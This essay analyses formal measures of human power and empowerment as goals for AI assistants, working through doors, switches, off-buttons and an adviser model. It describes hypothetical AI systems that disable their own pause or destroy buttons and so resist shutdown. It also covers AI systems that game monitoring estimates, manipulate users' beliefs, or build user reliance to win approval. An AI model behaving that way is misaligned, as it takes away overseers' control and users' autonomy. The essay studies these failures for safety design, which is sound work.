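Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a person who has four rooms they might want to enter and a board of seven switches irrelevant to all their goals. The person has three steps. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

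- With the switches working, the person can flip one of the seven or leave the board alone at each step. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With the doors working, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment therefore turns on the switches and leaves the person unable to enter any room. The problem gets worse with more time, since over ten steps the switches score 30 bits and the doors about 5.4.

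This version of empowerment counts whole histories, so flipping the same switches in a different order counts as a different result. But the robot would make the same choice if it counted only final states. Three steps are enough to reach 64 arrangements of the board (6 bits), while the doors give access to only five positions, the four rooms and the starting point (2.32 bits).

Effective empowerment does better here. If the person ignores the board and keeps trying the doors, the switches score 0 and the doors score 2 bits. But someone who can't get into any room may start flipping the switches at random, which would bring the score back up to 9 bits.

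The numbers are artificial, but most environments have far more details than people have goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is. An app that lets users change every colour but never export their data is similar to the switchboard.

### Doors that lead to the wrong rooms

For the second failure, suppose the robot reroutes the hall so that door A leads to room B, B to C, C to D and D to A. A person who follows the labels now always ends up in the wrong room. An onlooker who knows about the rerouting can still tell exactly which room the person wanted, because someone who ends up in B must have wanted A. The table compares the possible arrangements, again with three steps.

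| What the robot provides | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of reaching the room they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working switches, blocked doors | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Working doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Rerouted doors, person follows the labels | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 0% |
| Rerouted doors, person knows the layout | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that a score cannot guarantee that people reach their goals if it stays the same when goals swap outcomes. Individual power does change under the rerouting, because it depends on whether each goal leads to its own outcome. If the person follows the labels, every capability falls to 0, and their power falls to minus infinity unless the goal family includes something they have already attained.

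That criticism may be too harsh, since people learn. Once the person knows the layout, they can open door D to reach room A and have lost nothing. The empowerment score overstated what they could do on the first day, but it was accurate once they had learned the layout.

How much power a person loses while learning the layout depends mainly on whether their first mistake is reversible. If they have to stay in the first room they enter, what they learn comes too late to help. Suppose instead that they can return to the hall, each attempt takes one step, and after the first failure they try the other doors in random order. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, their individual power is about 1.10 bits, compared with 1.70 for doors that work as labelled. It rises to 1.70 once they know the layout.

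Learning doesn't help if the robot reshuffles the rooms every night. The person faces four doors that open onto random rooms, so from their point of view they have 0 bits of empowerment. But the robot knows each day's arrangement, and if it calculates the score using that arrangement, it gets 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by assuming that the person, the robot and the onlooker can all see the full state of the world. In practice, an AI system may have information about its own workings that its users lack.

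### The scrambled keyboard

Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already described this problem in *First Contact* (2022), using a keyboard as an example. Scrambling the keys doesn't change how much information a keypress carries about the next letter on the screen, but it makes typing much harder. To address this, they added a second term, the information that the current state carries about the user's command. They assumed that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them, which would lower this term.

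In a test of this idea, 12 people steered a cursor towards a target with a mouse. A program rotated the direction of the mouse by an angle it didn't reveal, and tried new angles to raise the combined score without knowing where the target was. It tended to settle on no rotation or 180 degrees. A complete reversal is fairly easy to get used to, because you just do the opposite of what you normally would. One participant found 90 degrees the hardest. With random rotations, people improved over ten rounds of practice, but they learned more slowly and performed worse in the end than with the angles the program chose. So practice can make some changes to the controls almost harmless, while others continue to hinder people.

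The remedy works only if confusion affects what people do. In the rerouted hall, someone who wants room A confidently opens door A. They also make every choice from the same starting point, so the current state carries no information about their choice, and the combined score is 2 bits whether or not the doors work.

A score can also miss power that people do have. Reddy and colleagues analysed earlier data from Lunar Lander in which an assistant kept players from crashing by ignoring many of their commands. When players were doing well, their commands carried less information about the next moment, so the one-step score was negatively correlated with success. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead measured information about the end of the round. The assistant had given players less influence over the next moment but more over where they landed.

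### How often the scores disagree

The switchboard and the rerouted doors are deliberately extreme. To test ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in their 50,000 random situations, divided into 1,000 environments with 50 states each. The best state was the same under empowerment and revelation in 57.8% of environments, and under revelation and the minimum set by individual power in 41.8%.

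They compare this with a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest revelation had higher empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment. If these situations were typical, a designer could use either measure without losing much.

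The test environments favoured agreement between the measures because they had no useless switches and no doors that led to the wrong rooms. The measures also agreed less in larger environments. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

### A warning light for deployed systems

Individual power depends on what people would do if they had other goals, which records of their behaviour can't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a different minimum for revelation, which designers can estimate from logs of how people use a system:

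goal revelation ≥ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the share of sessions in which people got what they were after. *q* is the average share of the listed goals that a session fulfilled, intended or not, so it is how often a goal picked at random from the list would be fulfilled. The goals may overlap here, but not in the minimum based on individual power.

Suppose the list has four goals, each session fulfils exactly one, and people get what they want 70% of the time. Then *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.25, and the minimum is 0.64 bits. If an update to the system reduces *p* to 0.4, the minimum falls to 0.08 bits, which would be a good reason to investigate.

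The minimum also rises when people do worse than chance. If nobody ever gets what they want, as in the rerouted hall, *p* is 0 and the minimum is 0.42 bits. Designers therefore also have to check that *p* is above *q*.

The formula also depends on all goals being equally common, and can be badly wrong if they aren't. Suppose 90% of people want room A and the robot takes everyone there regardless. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.25, the formula gives 1.37 bits, although the outcome reveals nothing about anyone's goal. Designers could correct this by shuffling the recorded goals among the sessions and using the share that still match the outcome as *q*. Here *q* would be 0.9 and the minimum would be 0.

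Two kinds of label are necessary. The first records which goals each session fulfilled, which a program can often check if the goals are precise enough. The second records which goal the person was pursuing, which someone has to infer or ask them about. Asking a sample of people afterwards what they wanted is much easier than predicting it before acting.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues would use the estimate to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding a system for a high estimate makes the estimate unreliable. The system might learn to influence the labels, for example by persuading people to report that they had wanted whatever they got. It could also get a higher reward by failing everyone. In the example with four equally common goals, cutting the success rate from 40% to zero would raise the reward from 0.08 bits to 0.42.

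### Convenient goals and flattering models

Individual power gives the right answer about the switches and the rerouted doors only because it uses a list of goals and a model of the person. An error in either can make the robot look better than it is.

Suppose a list contains eight things people might want from a customer-service assistant. If they can get all eight, they have 3 bits of power. If the assistant blocks four of them, including cancelling a subscription, they have 2 bits. But if the list describes each of the other four in four slightly different versions, there are 16 attainable goals and the score is 4 bits. Unattainable goals add nothing, so deleting the blocked ones from the list wouldn't change the score. An auditor who saw only the score couldn't tell that anyone had wanted to cancel.

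Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have announced a companion paper on how a robot could game the choice of goals and how a different system design might prevent it, but the paper doesn't seem to be public yet. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state of the world as a goal. This would stop anyone from tailoring the list of goals, but it would also bring back the switchboard problem. The person can reach 64 states with the switches and only five with the doors, so their individual power, ignoring delay, is 6 bits with the switches and 2.32 with the doors. To make the doors score higher, someone has to decide that rooms matter more than switches.

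A wrong model of the person can also hide the rerouted doors. If the robot believes the person has learned the new layout, it calculates 2 bits of power and has no reason to correct the labels. But if the person is still following the labels, they never arrive. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in these systems, particularly about human behaviour. It could arise if training adjusted the model of the person to raise the score instead of to predict what people do. Training the model only for accuracy would remove that incentive, but the robot's actions would still affect what it observes. If it steers people away from a door they tend to misuse, it may never see the mistakes that would correct its model.

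A world model can also be too coarse. If it has a single state for "payment sent", a payment that arrives and one that disappears count as the same success. The robot could then give people the highest score for being able to pay their rent even if their landlords received nothing.

Writing a world model by hand for every new situation is impractical, so researchers have tried having language models do it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models written descriptions of simple games and asked for formal models of them. Of the 135 formal models produced, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the versions the researchers had written. Most of the errors were additions, such as allowing four possible bids in a game that has two. With more open-ended situations, four of the five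 language models tended to leave out things they should have included.

Djaffal and colleagues didn't measure how these errors affect empowerment, but the errors could distort the score. If every bid leads to a different outcome, two invented bids give a player one extra bit of empowerment. If the model leaves out a person, that person can lose every option without affecting the total.

Some of the mismatches were legitimate differences in how finely the models divided up the world, but these can change the score too. Two reasonable models of the same situation can therefore give different scores for how much power someone has, and an AI that could choose between them might choose the one that gives the higher score.

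Unexpected details in a description may also affect the world a language model builds from it. In one workplace scenario, the language model produced a world with 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States. The researchers generated only one world for each version, and identical requests in the game tests gave varying results, so the country name may not have caused the difference.

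Such errors may be hard to catch in use. The automated content checks passed all 135 game models, including those with the wrong structure. Comparing the models with the researchers' own versions exposed the errors, but in a new situation there will usually be no such version to compare with.

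## Is power real if the AI could take it away?

Suppose every door in the hall now locks itself after use, and the robot holds the only keys. Whenever the person asks for a room, the robot opens it at once. The person can enter any of the four rooms, so their empowerment and individual power (ignoring delay) are both 2 bits, the same as if they held the keys. Both measures hold the robot's current policy fixed, and under that policy every request succeeds.

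Both measures do fall when the robot intends to refuse a request. If it would open A, B and C but not D, both scores drop to 1.58 bits, even if nobody ever asks for D. The measures miss only refusals that the robot could make but doesn't plan to.

An AI that ran someone's bank account, diary and front door could be in the same position if it carried out every instruction within limits it set itself. If those limits were wide, the person's score would be high. If the AI narrowed them a year later for a reason nobody foresaw, the score would fall only then, with no earlier sign of the change.

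### A kind master

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone in this position is free. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that they are not. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he is still a slave, because the master could interfere at any time and nobody could stop him. Pettit defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that nobody has an unchecked ability to interfere with you, whether or not they use it. He later argued that open doors don't make you free if a doorkeeper can shut them, since otherwise you could make yourself free just by charming the doorkeeper.

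*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this argument to superintelligent AI. It argues that even a benevolent system would make people unfree if it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, just as a pet is unfree even if its owner loves it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that what matters is how likely interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subdue a village but only wants to be left alone. If there is almost no chance that he will come down from the hills, the villagers have lost almost no freedom. Carter and Kramer can still explain much of what is bad about having a master, because they count combinations of actions. If the robot opens doors only for people who are polite to it, a polite person can enter any of the four rooms, but a rude one is stuck in the hall. That gives five combinations of manners and places,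 or 2.32 bits. Someone with their own keys can be polite or rude and enter any room, which gives eight combinations, or 3 bits. A goal family that lists only the rooms gives 2 bits in both cases, so it doesn't capture the freedom lost by having to be polite to the robot.

I find the reply convincing about the giant, whose habits the villagers know, but less so about AI. If the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning against the person each day, the chance that it does so within ten years is about 31%. If the daily chance is 1 in a million, the ten-year chance is about 0.4%. The answer depends on this daily chance, which nobody knows how to measure for a capable AI, and the AI may behave well for years in either case.

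Brian Barry drew a related distinction in a 1980 article, *Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?* He split a person's success, the chance that they get what they want, into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness

Luck is the chance that a person would get what they want without trying, and decisiveness is the difference that trying makes. If the robot carries everyone to room B, a person who wants B has a success of 1, all of it luck. If the robot opens doors on request, the person has to ask, so all of their success is decisiveness. But Barry used "power" only for the ability to get one's way against opposition. By that standard, the person who asks is lucky too, because they get their way only as long as the robot doesn't oppose them.

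Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats domination as *illegitimate* power over someone, which leaves room for harmless power. A basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agreed to this and it serves their interests. Bales expects that AI systems that ran the economy and the armed forces would probably dominate people in Pettit's sense even if they never used their power. The one exception is that AI systems that cared about people might build institutions that limited what any of them could do. Pettit's view therefore allows powerful machines, but only if something other than their own goodwill holds them back.

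### What a person can secure whatever the AI does

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns Pettit's idea into a formula. For each utility function *u*, which scores what happens by how much someone would value it, a person's guaranteed value is

*W*(*u*) = max over the person's policies of (min over the AI's behaviour of *V*(*u*))

*V*(*u*) is the discounted total of *u* over time when the person picks the plan with the best worst case and the AI then does whatever would hurt that plan most. The person's guaranteed power is the collection of these values, one for every *u*.

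The difference between what a person can get from the AI as it actually behaves and what they can guarantee is the *benevolence credit*. It can't be negative, because the AI's actual behaviour is never worse than its worst possible behaviour. Oberman uses it to work out how much someone has lost since the AI arrived:

loss = displacement + lost guarantee − benevolence credit

Displacement is how much less the person could achieve without the AI now than at the start. The lost guarantee is how much less they can secure with the AI present than they could now achieve without it.

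Oberman's AI can only give advice, but the same calculation works for a robot that holds a person's keys. In the table, the person wants room D, which is worth 1 to them. They could go through every door before the robot came, and they would get the keys back if it left.

| Arrangement | Power under present policy | Displacement | Lost guarantee | Benevolence credit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
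| Person holds the keys | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot holds the keys and opens any door on request | 2 bits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot holds the keys and refuses to open D | 1.58 bits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot has bricked up D and returned the other keys | 1.58 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Like the older measures, the total loss doesn't distinguish the first two rows, but its parts do. In the second row, the robot's good behaviour exactly offsets the person's lost guarantee. Oberman's own example works the same way. A person repeats a task worth 1 per round and follows the AI's advice in some share of rounds, called their reliance. If their reliance is 30%, they can guarantee only 0.7 per round. An AI that always recommends what they would have done anyway leaves them with the full 1, so the credit is 0.3 and the loss is zero, even though they couldn't resist if the AI's advice changed.

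### Ranking situations without a list of goals

Guaranteed power is a long list of values, and Oberman leaves many pairs of lists unranked. Without an AI, situation A gives a person at least as much power as situation B if they could bring about from A every future they could bring about from B. A "future" here records how much time they spend in each state and what they do there, with later time counting for less. Equivalently, whatever they wanted, they could do at least as well from A as from B. When an AI is present, the comparison uses guaranteed values instead.

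A hall with four open doors therefore ranks above one with only three of those doors open. Someone who can open only A and B can't be compared with someone who can open only C and D, whereas Pattanaik and Xu's conditions would rank them equally. Oberman gives the example of a rich but housebound person and a poor but mobile one.

Oberman's ordering avoids some earlier mistakes by leaving some pairs of situations unranked. Individual power, for example, can reward a robot for rewiring a hall's random doors so that they all lead to room A. The ordering doesn't rank the original hall against the rewired one, because each can produce a future that the other can't. It also doesn't need a goal family. Any measure that never falls when a person gains new futures must agree with the ordering wherever the ordering ranks two situations, so a result proved for the ordering holds for all such measures.

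The drawback is that most real choices involve giving up one thing for another, and the ordering doesn't rank the options in those cases. It doesn't even rank four working doors above a board of useless switches.

### When every guarantee is close to zero

A more serious problem appears as the AI becomes more capable. Suppose the robot could weld all four doors shut and nobody could prevent it. The person's guarantee is then zero for every room, no matter who holds the keys, whether the person has a spare set, or whether the robot has promised never to touch the doors. All these arrangements score the same, although most people would much prefer some of them to others.

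Oberman's example avoids this because the AI can act only through the person's reliance. At 30% reliance, it can spoil at most 30% of the rounds. If the AI could also cut off the person's electricity, low reliance would protect them much less.

The same problem arises between people. Your neighbours could probably lock you in your house if they all worked together, so by a measure that allowed for every possible conspiracy, nobody has ever been free. Pettit can answer that laws and other people hold the neighbours back. A usable guarantee for AI needs a similar limit. The worst case should cover only what the AI could do with its tools and access, given the people who could stop it. If the robot can't weld and doors A and B have a mechanical release on the inside of the hall, the person is guaranteed two rooms, or 1 bit. Designers can raise that number by fitting more releases. But the measure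 becomes less informative as the AI finds more ways around such limits, which is when people would most want to compare arrangements.

Sparrow might accept this verdict, since everybody near such an AI really is at its mercy. That may be a reason not to build one, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how to run one.

Guaranteed power also excludes options that depend on help the AI could withdraw. If door C is too heavy for the person and the robot lifts it every morning, room C does not count. A robot that maximised guaranteed power would have a good reason to fit a lever so that the person could lift the door alone, but no reason to lift the door in the meantime.

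It is tempting to add the benevolence credit back in, but the guarantee plus the full credit is just what the person gets under the AI's actual behaviour, which is where we started. A compromise would count part of the credit:

score = guarantee + *w* × benevolence credit

With *w* = 0.99, the helpful robot with the keys scores 0.99 for room D, and giving the person the keys scores 1. Someone still has to choose *w*, but the measure no longer collapses when the AI is very capable, because most of the score depends on what the AI actually does. If we read *w* as the chance that the AI stays benevolent, this is close to Carter and Kramer's view, with the pessimistic assumption that an AI that stops being benevolent does the worst it can.

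### Planning for the robot to fail

Heitzig and Potham suggest something similar for the robot's own planning. In an appendix, they add a small chance at each step that the robot stops working and does nothing. In a second version, the robot may become corrupted, which reverses the sign of its score in the plan. The robot then has to plan for a corrupted version of itself that would try to reduce human power. They also mention a version in which the failed robot acts at random. They hope this would stop the robot from making people too dependent on it.

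The hall gives an idea of how strong the effect is. Suppose now that the keys are lost if the robot breaks down. While it works, it opens any door on request and the person has 2 bits. If it fails, they have 0 bits from then on. The robot could instead hand over the keys, which the person will sometimes fumble, so that they get into the room they want only part of the time. With Heitzig and Potham's formula, a discount factor of 0.99 for the robot, ζ = 2 and the other parameters at 1, the robot should hand over the keys if the person's success rate with them is above this level:

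| Assumed chance of failure per step | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 2% | 58% |

A robot that assumes it will never fail won't give control to anyone who ever makes a mistake. If it assumes a small risk of failure, it becomes much more willing to let people do things for themselves, even when they do them a little worse. Heitzig and Potham propose an assumed failure rate larger than one minus the robot's discount factor, which here means more than 1% per step. That is probably far above the real rate for a well-made robot, so it is better understood as a setting for how much independence people should keep.

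Planning for a hostile version of itself should also give the robot a reason not to collect tools, since a corrupted robot would inherit them, and a reason to fit locks that it can't override. If a hostile robot could weld the doors anyway, giving the person the keys wouldn't help in that case. But that case has a small weight, so the robot can still use the rest of the plan to distinguish good arrangements from bad ones. All this depends on whether the robot's world model can predict what a hostile version of the robot would do. Heitzig and Potham haven't tested the idea.

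### Which buttons the robot leaves working

Heitzig and Potham work out how their robot would treat off-switches, leaving out the allowance for failure. The person has a pause button, which also restarts the robot, and a destroy button. The robot decides which buttons work. A working button adds one bit to the person's power, because they can choose whether to press it. The robot's help adds another *d* bits, which the person loses while the robot is paused, or permanently if they destroy it. The robot expects that, at each step, the person will have it paused with probability *p* and will destroy it with probability *q*.

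For most settings, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. A pause takes away some of the robot's help for a while, but being able to pause it gives the person a useful choice. Destruction removes the help forever, and over a long future this loss outweighs one extra bit of choice now. If the person is very likely to press pause, or the robot's help is very valuable, the robot disables the pause button as well.

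In their numerical example, the person has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot's discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot leaves the pause button working if *p* is below about 1 in 11. This seems too generous, because the calculation raises the number of bits to a power, whereas the formula for long-term power raises 2 to the number of bits. With that formula, and ξ and η at 1, the condition for leaving the pause button on is

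*p* < 1 ÷ (γ × (2ᵈ − 1))

If the robot's help is worth one bit, this always holds. At three bits, *p* has to be below about 14%, and at ten bits, below about 0.1%. The condition is stricter for the destroy button. With one bit of help and a 5% chance of a pause, the robot allows its own destruction only if the chance that the person goes through with it is below about 0.2% per step.

Heitzig and Potham's qualitative result still holds, but the robot's tolerance for being paused falls very quickly as people come to depend on it. It refuses to be paused because, by its own measure, people would be worse off without it, not because it values its own survival. It would refuse most firmly in a society that had given it the most work.

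A robot that expects to break down has a reason to teach people to manage without it. Teaching them reduces *d*, which makes the robot more willing to leave the buttons on.

### Obeying an order that nobody gives

Carey and Everitt define control by what happens when someone tells the AI to stop. Their obedience requirement has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version requires that the AI never carries on after a person asks it to shut down, which an AI can satisfy by making sure that nobody ever asks. The stronger version requires that the AI would certainly shut down if somebody asked, even if in practice nobody will. Heitzig and Potham's robot fails the stronger version whenever it disables the pause button.

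Carey and Everitt prove that if an AI meets the stronger requirement, along with vigilance and caution, the average outcome for the person is at or above a neutral level. Their definitions still allow some manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, as long as the person would be better off overall if they let it continue.

Even the stronger test falls short of Pettit's standard, because it covers every order the person might give but only the AI's actual policy. An AI that obeys today but could stop obeying tomorrow therefore passes. The model does allow for a request that shuts the AI down directly, like pulling out a plug. The AI can't refuse such a request when it is made, though it may have rerouted its power supply beforehand.

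In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making an AI corrigible, or open to correction, by giving it the overriding goal of empowering certain designated people to guide, correct and control it. In Heitzig and Potham's design, the robot accepts correction only as a side effect of its goal of giving people power in general, and other kinds of power can outweigh the power to correct it. In Potham and Harms's design, nothing should outweigh the designated people's power to correct the AI. Everyone else would depend on what those people decided.

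Max Harms also tried to express this kind of power as a formula. It measures how much better the outcome is for someone when their order reflects their own wishes than when it reflects randomly chosen wishes. His example is a queen, Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and orders her favourite 90% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time, her power is about 31. If they always bring it, her power is about 57. If they read her face and bring pizza whatever she orders, her power is zero and she is, in Barry's terms, entirely lucky.

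To get that zero, the formula has to include orders that don't match the person's real wishes. Harms later found that this created a loophole. Suppose the kitchen also has a dish that everyone rates at −100. The servants could serve it whenever Alice's order matches the wish they read on her face, and follow the order whenever it doesn't. The formula would then give her a power of about 102, much higher than with honest servants, but she would get the awful dish nine times out of ten. Harms withdrew the formula and now presents it as a warning.

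The loophole comes from subtracting luck. An AI can increase the difference that someone's choices make by improving what happens when they choose, or by making things terrible if they don't. A robot that maximised decisiveness in Barry's sense could threaten to flood the hall unless the person picked a door. The resulting measure is useful for describing how much power someone has, but dangerous to maximise.

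### Adding "replace the AI" to the goals

A simpler repair would be to put "replace the AI" in the goal family, so that a robot would lower people's power by preventing its own replacement. The two-button example suggests that this isn't enough. The goals in that example already include destroying the robot, and the choice is worth a full bit, yet the robot usually gives it up. Adding replacement to a list of 1,000 goals that the person can certainly reach would add only about 0.0014 bits. Designers could give replacement an enormous weight instead, but that would come close to Potham and Harms's proposal and would no longer treat all goals alike.

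The robot calculates people's chance of replacing it by assuming it will follow its current policy. If it would step aside under that policy, replacement counts as attainable, even if the robot could change the policy before anyone asked. It would be better to require that people be able to replace the robot even if it resists. This is less demanding than guaranteeing every goal, and engineers can help meet the requirement, for example by keeping the power supply and a spare set of keys out of the robot's reach. The guarantee may still fail against a sufficiently capable AI.

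Having a replacement ready probably matters more than listing it as a goal. The robot resists destruction because people would permanently lose its help. If a second robot with the same abilities and the same buttons could take over at once, people would lose nothing, and the first robot would have no reason to object. This works well for a worn-out robot, but less well when people want a replacement because they think the robot has the wrong idea of what power is. The robot would judge its successor by that same idea and might conclude that the new robot would leave people worse off.

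## What if the AI changes how people decide or what they want?

Suppose the person in the hall holds the keys, every door works, and a spare robot is ready to replace the first. The first robot praises room A all week, and by Friday the person wants A and goes there every day. Their empowerment is still 2 bits, because it doesn't depend on how they actually choose. Ignoring delay, their individual power is also still 2 bits, because they could reach any room they wanted, whatever made them want it. Their guaranteed power hasn't changed either, since nothing stops them from entering B, C or D.

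In 1974, the political theorist Steven Lukes called this kind of influence the third dimension of power. Earlier writers had described power as getting people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, or as keeping some options from coming up for a decision. Lukes added shaping what people want, which, as Oberman notes, leaves them with no grievance to report.

Effective empowerment falls to 0 bits once the person always goes to A, but it would fall just as far if they had found out for themselves that they like A. A robot rewarded for effective empowerment would also have a reason to make people fickle, because someone who picks a door at random every morning scores 2 bits.

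A robot rewarded for satisfying people's wishes gains by persuading them to want whatever is easiest to supply. Individual power gives a robot no such incentive, because every goal in the family counts the same whether or not anyone has it. But for the same reason, the robot loses nothing if it changes people's wants as a side effect.

### Useful false beliefs

People's beliefs can affect individual power, because the robot's model of a person may include those beliefs. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another when correct beliefs would make it harder for them to reach their goals. This could happen in dilemmas where people who predict one another correctly mostly end up with bad outcomes. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is a fault, since it happens only when total human power goes up by their measure. But that defence is circular if the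 question is whether the measure captures power.

Their suggested penalty on false beliefs about other people's behaviour would also give the robot a reason to share what it knows about how people act. The penalty wouldn't cover other false beliefs, such as a mistaken belief about what is in room A.

Individual power can also be higher when a person depends on the robot. Someone who opens the wrong door 30% of the time has 0.97 bits of power with ζ = 2. If they ask the robot for directions each time and it always answers correctly, they have 2 bits, and the score stays there even if they forget the layout completely. The robot would count the forgetting as a loss only if it planned for its own failure.

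### An adviser that gains from being relied on

Oberman models how such dependence could grow. The AI can only talk, and the person follows its advice in a share ε of rounds, which is their reliance. The rest of the time they do what they would have done anyway:

next state ~ (1 − ε) × *T*₀(state) + ε × *D*(state, message)

*T*₀ gives the probability of each next state when the person acts on their own, and *D* gives it when they follow the message. Reliance then changes from round to round:

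new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. If reliance is 20%, η is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its next value is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 27%. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance settles at η ÷ (η + δ), or about 67%.

Oberman's everyday example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later they can't work out the route alone. Their goals haven't changed, and no single answer did any harm. The model leaves out drivers who use advice to make their own plans, such as one who guesses from an odd turn that there is traffic ahead and chooses another road.

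The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on the adviser question its answers less and rate them higher, by α for each unit of reliance. The adviser can give the most helpful answer, or it can send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. That message costs *c* in approval now, but raises approval in every later round. If reliance doesn't fade, building it pays when

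α × η × (1 − ε) × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) > *c*

where γ is the adviser's discount factor. In Oberman's worked example, α = 1, η = 0.01 and *c* = 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the sum in brackets is 9, so the first such message returns 0.09 and isn't worth its cost. With γ = 0.95, the sum is 19 and the message returns 0.19. This more patient adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds, until it reaches about 47% and another message would no longer pay for itself. It then gives plain answers for good. With γ = 0.99 it would stop at about 90%.

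In each round, the person in the example chooses between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. Both kinds of message recommend the easy task, so at 47% reliance the person does the hard task in only 53% of rounds.

Now suppose that reliance returns to zero after every session. A message sent in the first of 15 rounds has 14 rounds in which to pay off, and with γ = 0.95 it returns

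0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This return is less than the cost of 0.1, so the adviser never builds reliance. A 16-round session adds one more term, which raises the return to 0.102, so the adviser does build reliance.

The switch has little effect in a 16-round session, where the adviser sends only one such message and reliance reaches 1%. In a 50-round session, it would send 27, and reliance would reach about 24%. The exact threshold depends on numbers that Oberman chose for illustration, but it is plausible that an adviser that seeks approval has more to gain from building reliance when the relationship lasts longer.

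### Caps and resets

A safety check at launch wouldn't prevent this. Oberman considers a rule that no message may change the outcome by more than the person's current reliance. Every message satisfies this rule automatically, even as reliance grows.

A cap that keeps reliance below a fixed level protects what the person can guarantee. In the example with two tasks, a 20% cap lets them always do the valued task in at least 80% of rounds. The general bound is much weaker, because one bad step can have lasting effects. It limits the loss to the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, the most anyone could lose is 20. A 1% cap limits the loss to 4, but a 5% cap gives a bound of 20, so it guarantees no protection. The adviser may still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

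A reset after each short session removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but doesn't limit how fast reliance can grow within the session. If each message could close a fifth of the remaining gap to full reliance, an adviser with some other motive could raise reliance from zero to 87% by the tenth round. A reset may also be hard to carry out, because a company can erase an assistant's memory but not the user's habit of relying on it. Oberman allows for a reset that leaves some reliance in place, but a trusting user would then start every session already exposed to the adviser's influence.

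Neither safeguard restores what the person has already lost. Suppose the adviser always recommends a step from a good situation into a bad one, and there is no way back. With reliance capped at 1%, the chance that the person is still in the good situation after 100 rounds is only about 37%.

The model doesn't cover changes in what people want, which Oberman leaves for future work, or loss of skill. It assumes that people remain as capable on their own as they were at the start. But a real driver forgets the roads, and a reset that lowered the driver's reliance wouldn't bring that knowledge back.

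### What happens in real conversations

Oberman's adviser builds reliance because reliance raises approval. Some evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The paper defines people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show any of these directly. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead there. Anthropic gives these rates for the severe level:

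| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents facts | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

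The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, they had done things that didn't fit their values, such as sending a partner a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the AI.

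The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values. This is partly true by definition, since one of the signs was regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

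These results fit Oberman's assumption but don't confirm it, because the study didn't follow individual users to see whether their ratings rose as they came to rely on Claude. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. It chose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Its choices didn't much change how common such answers were, so the model neither amplified nor corrected the pattern in users' ratings.

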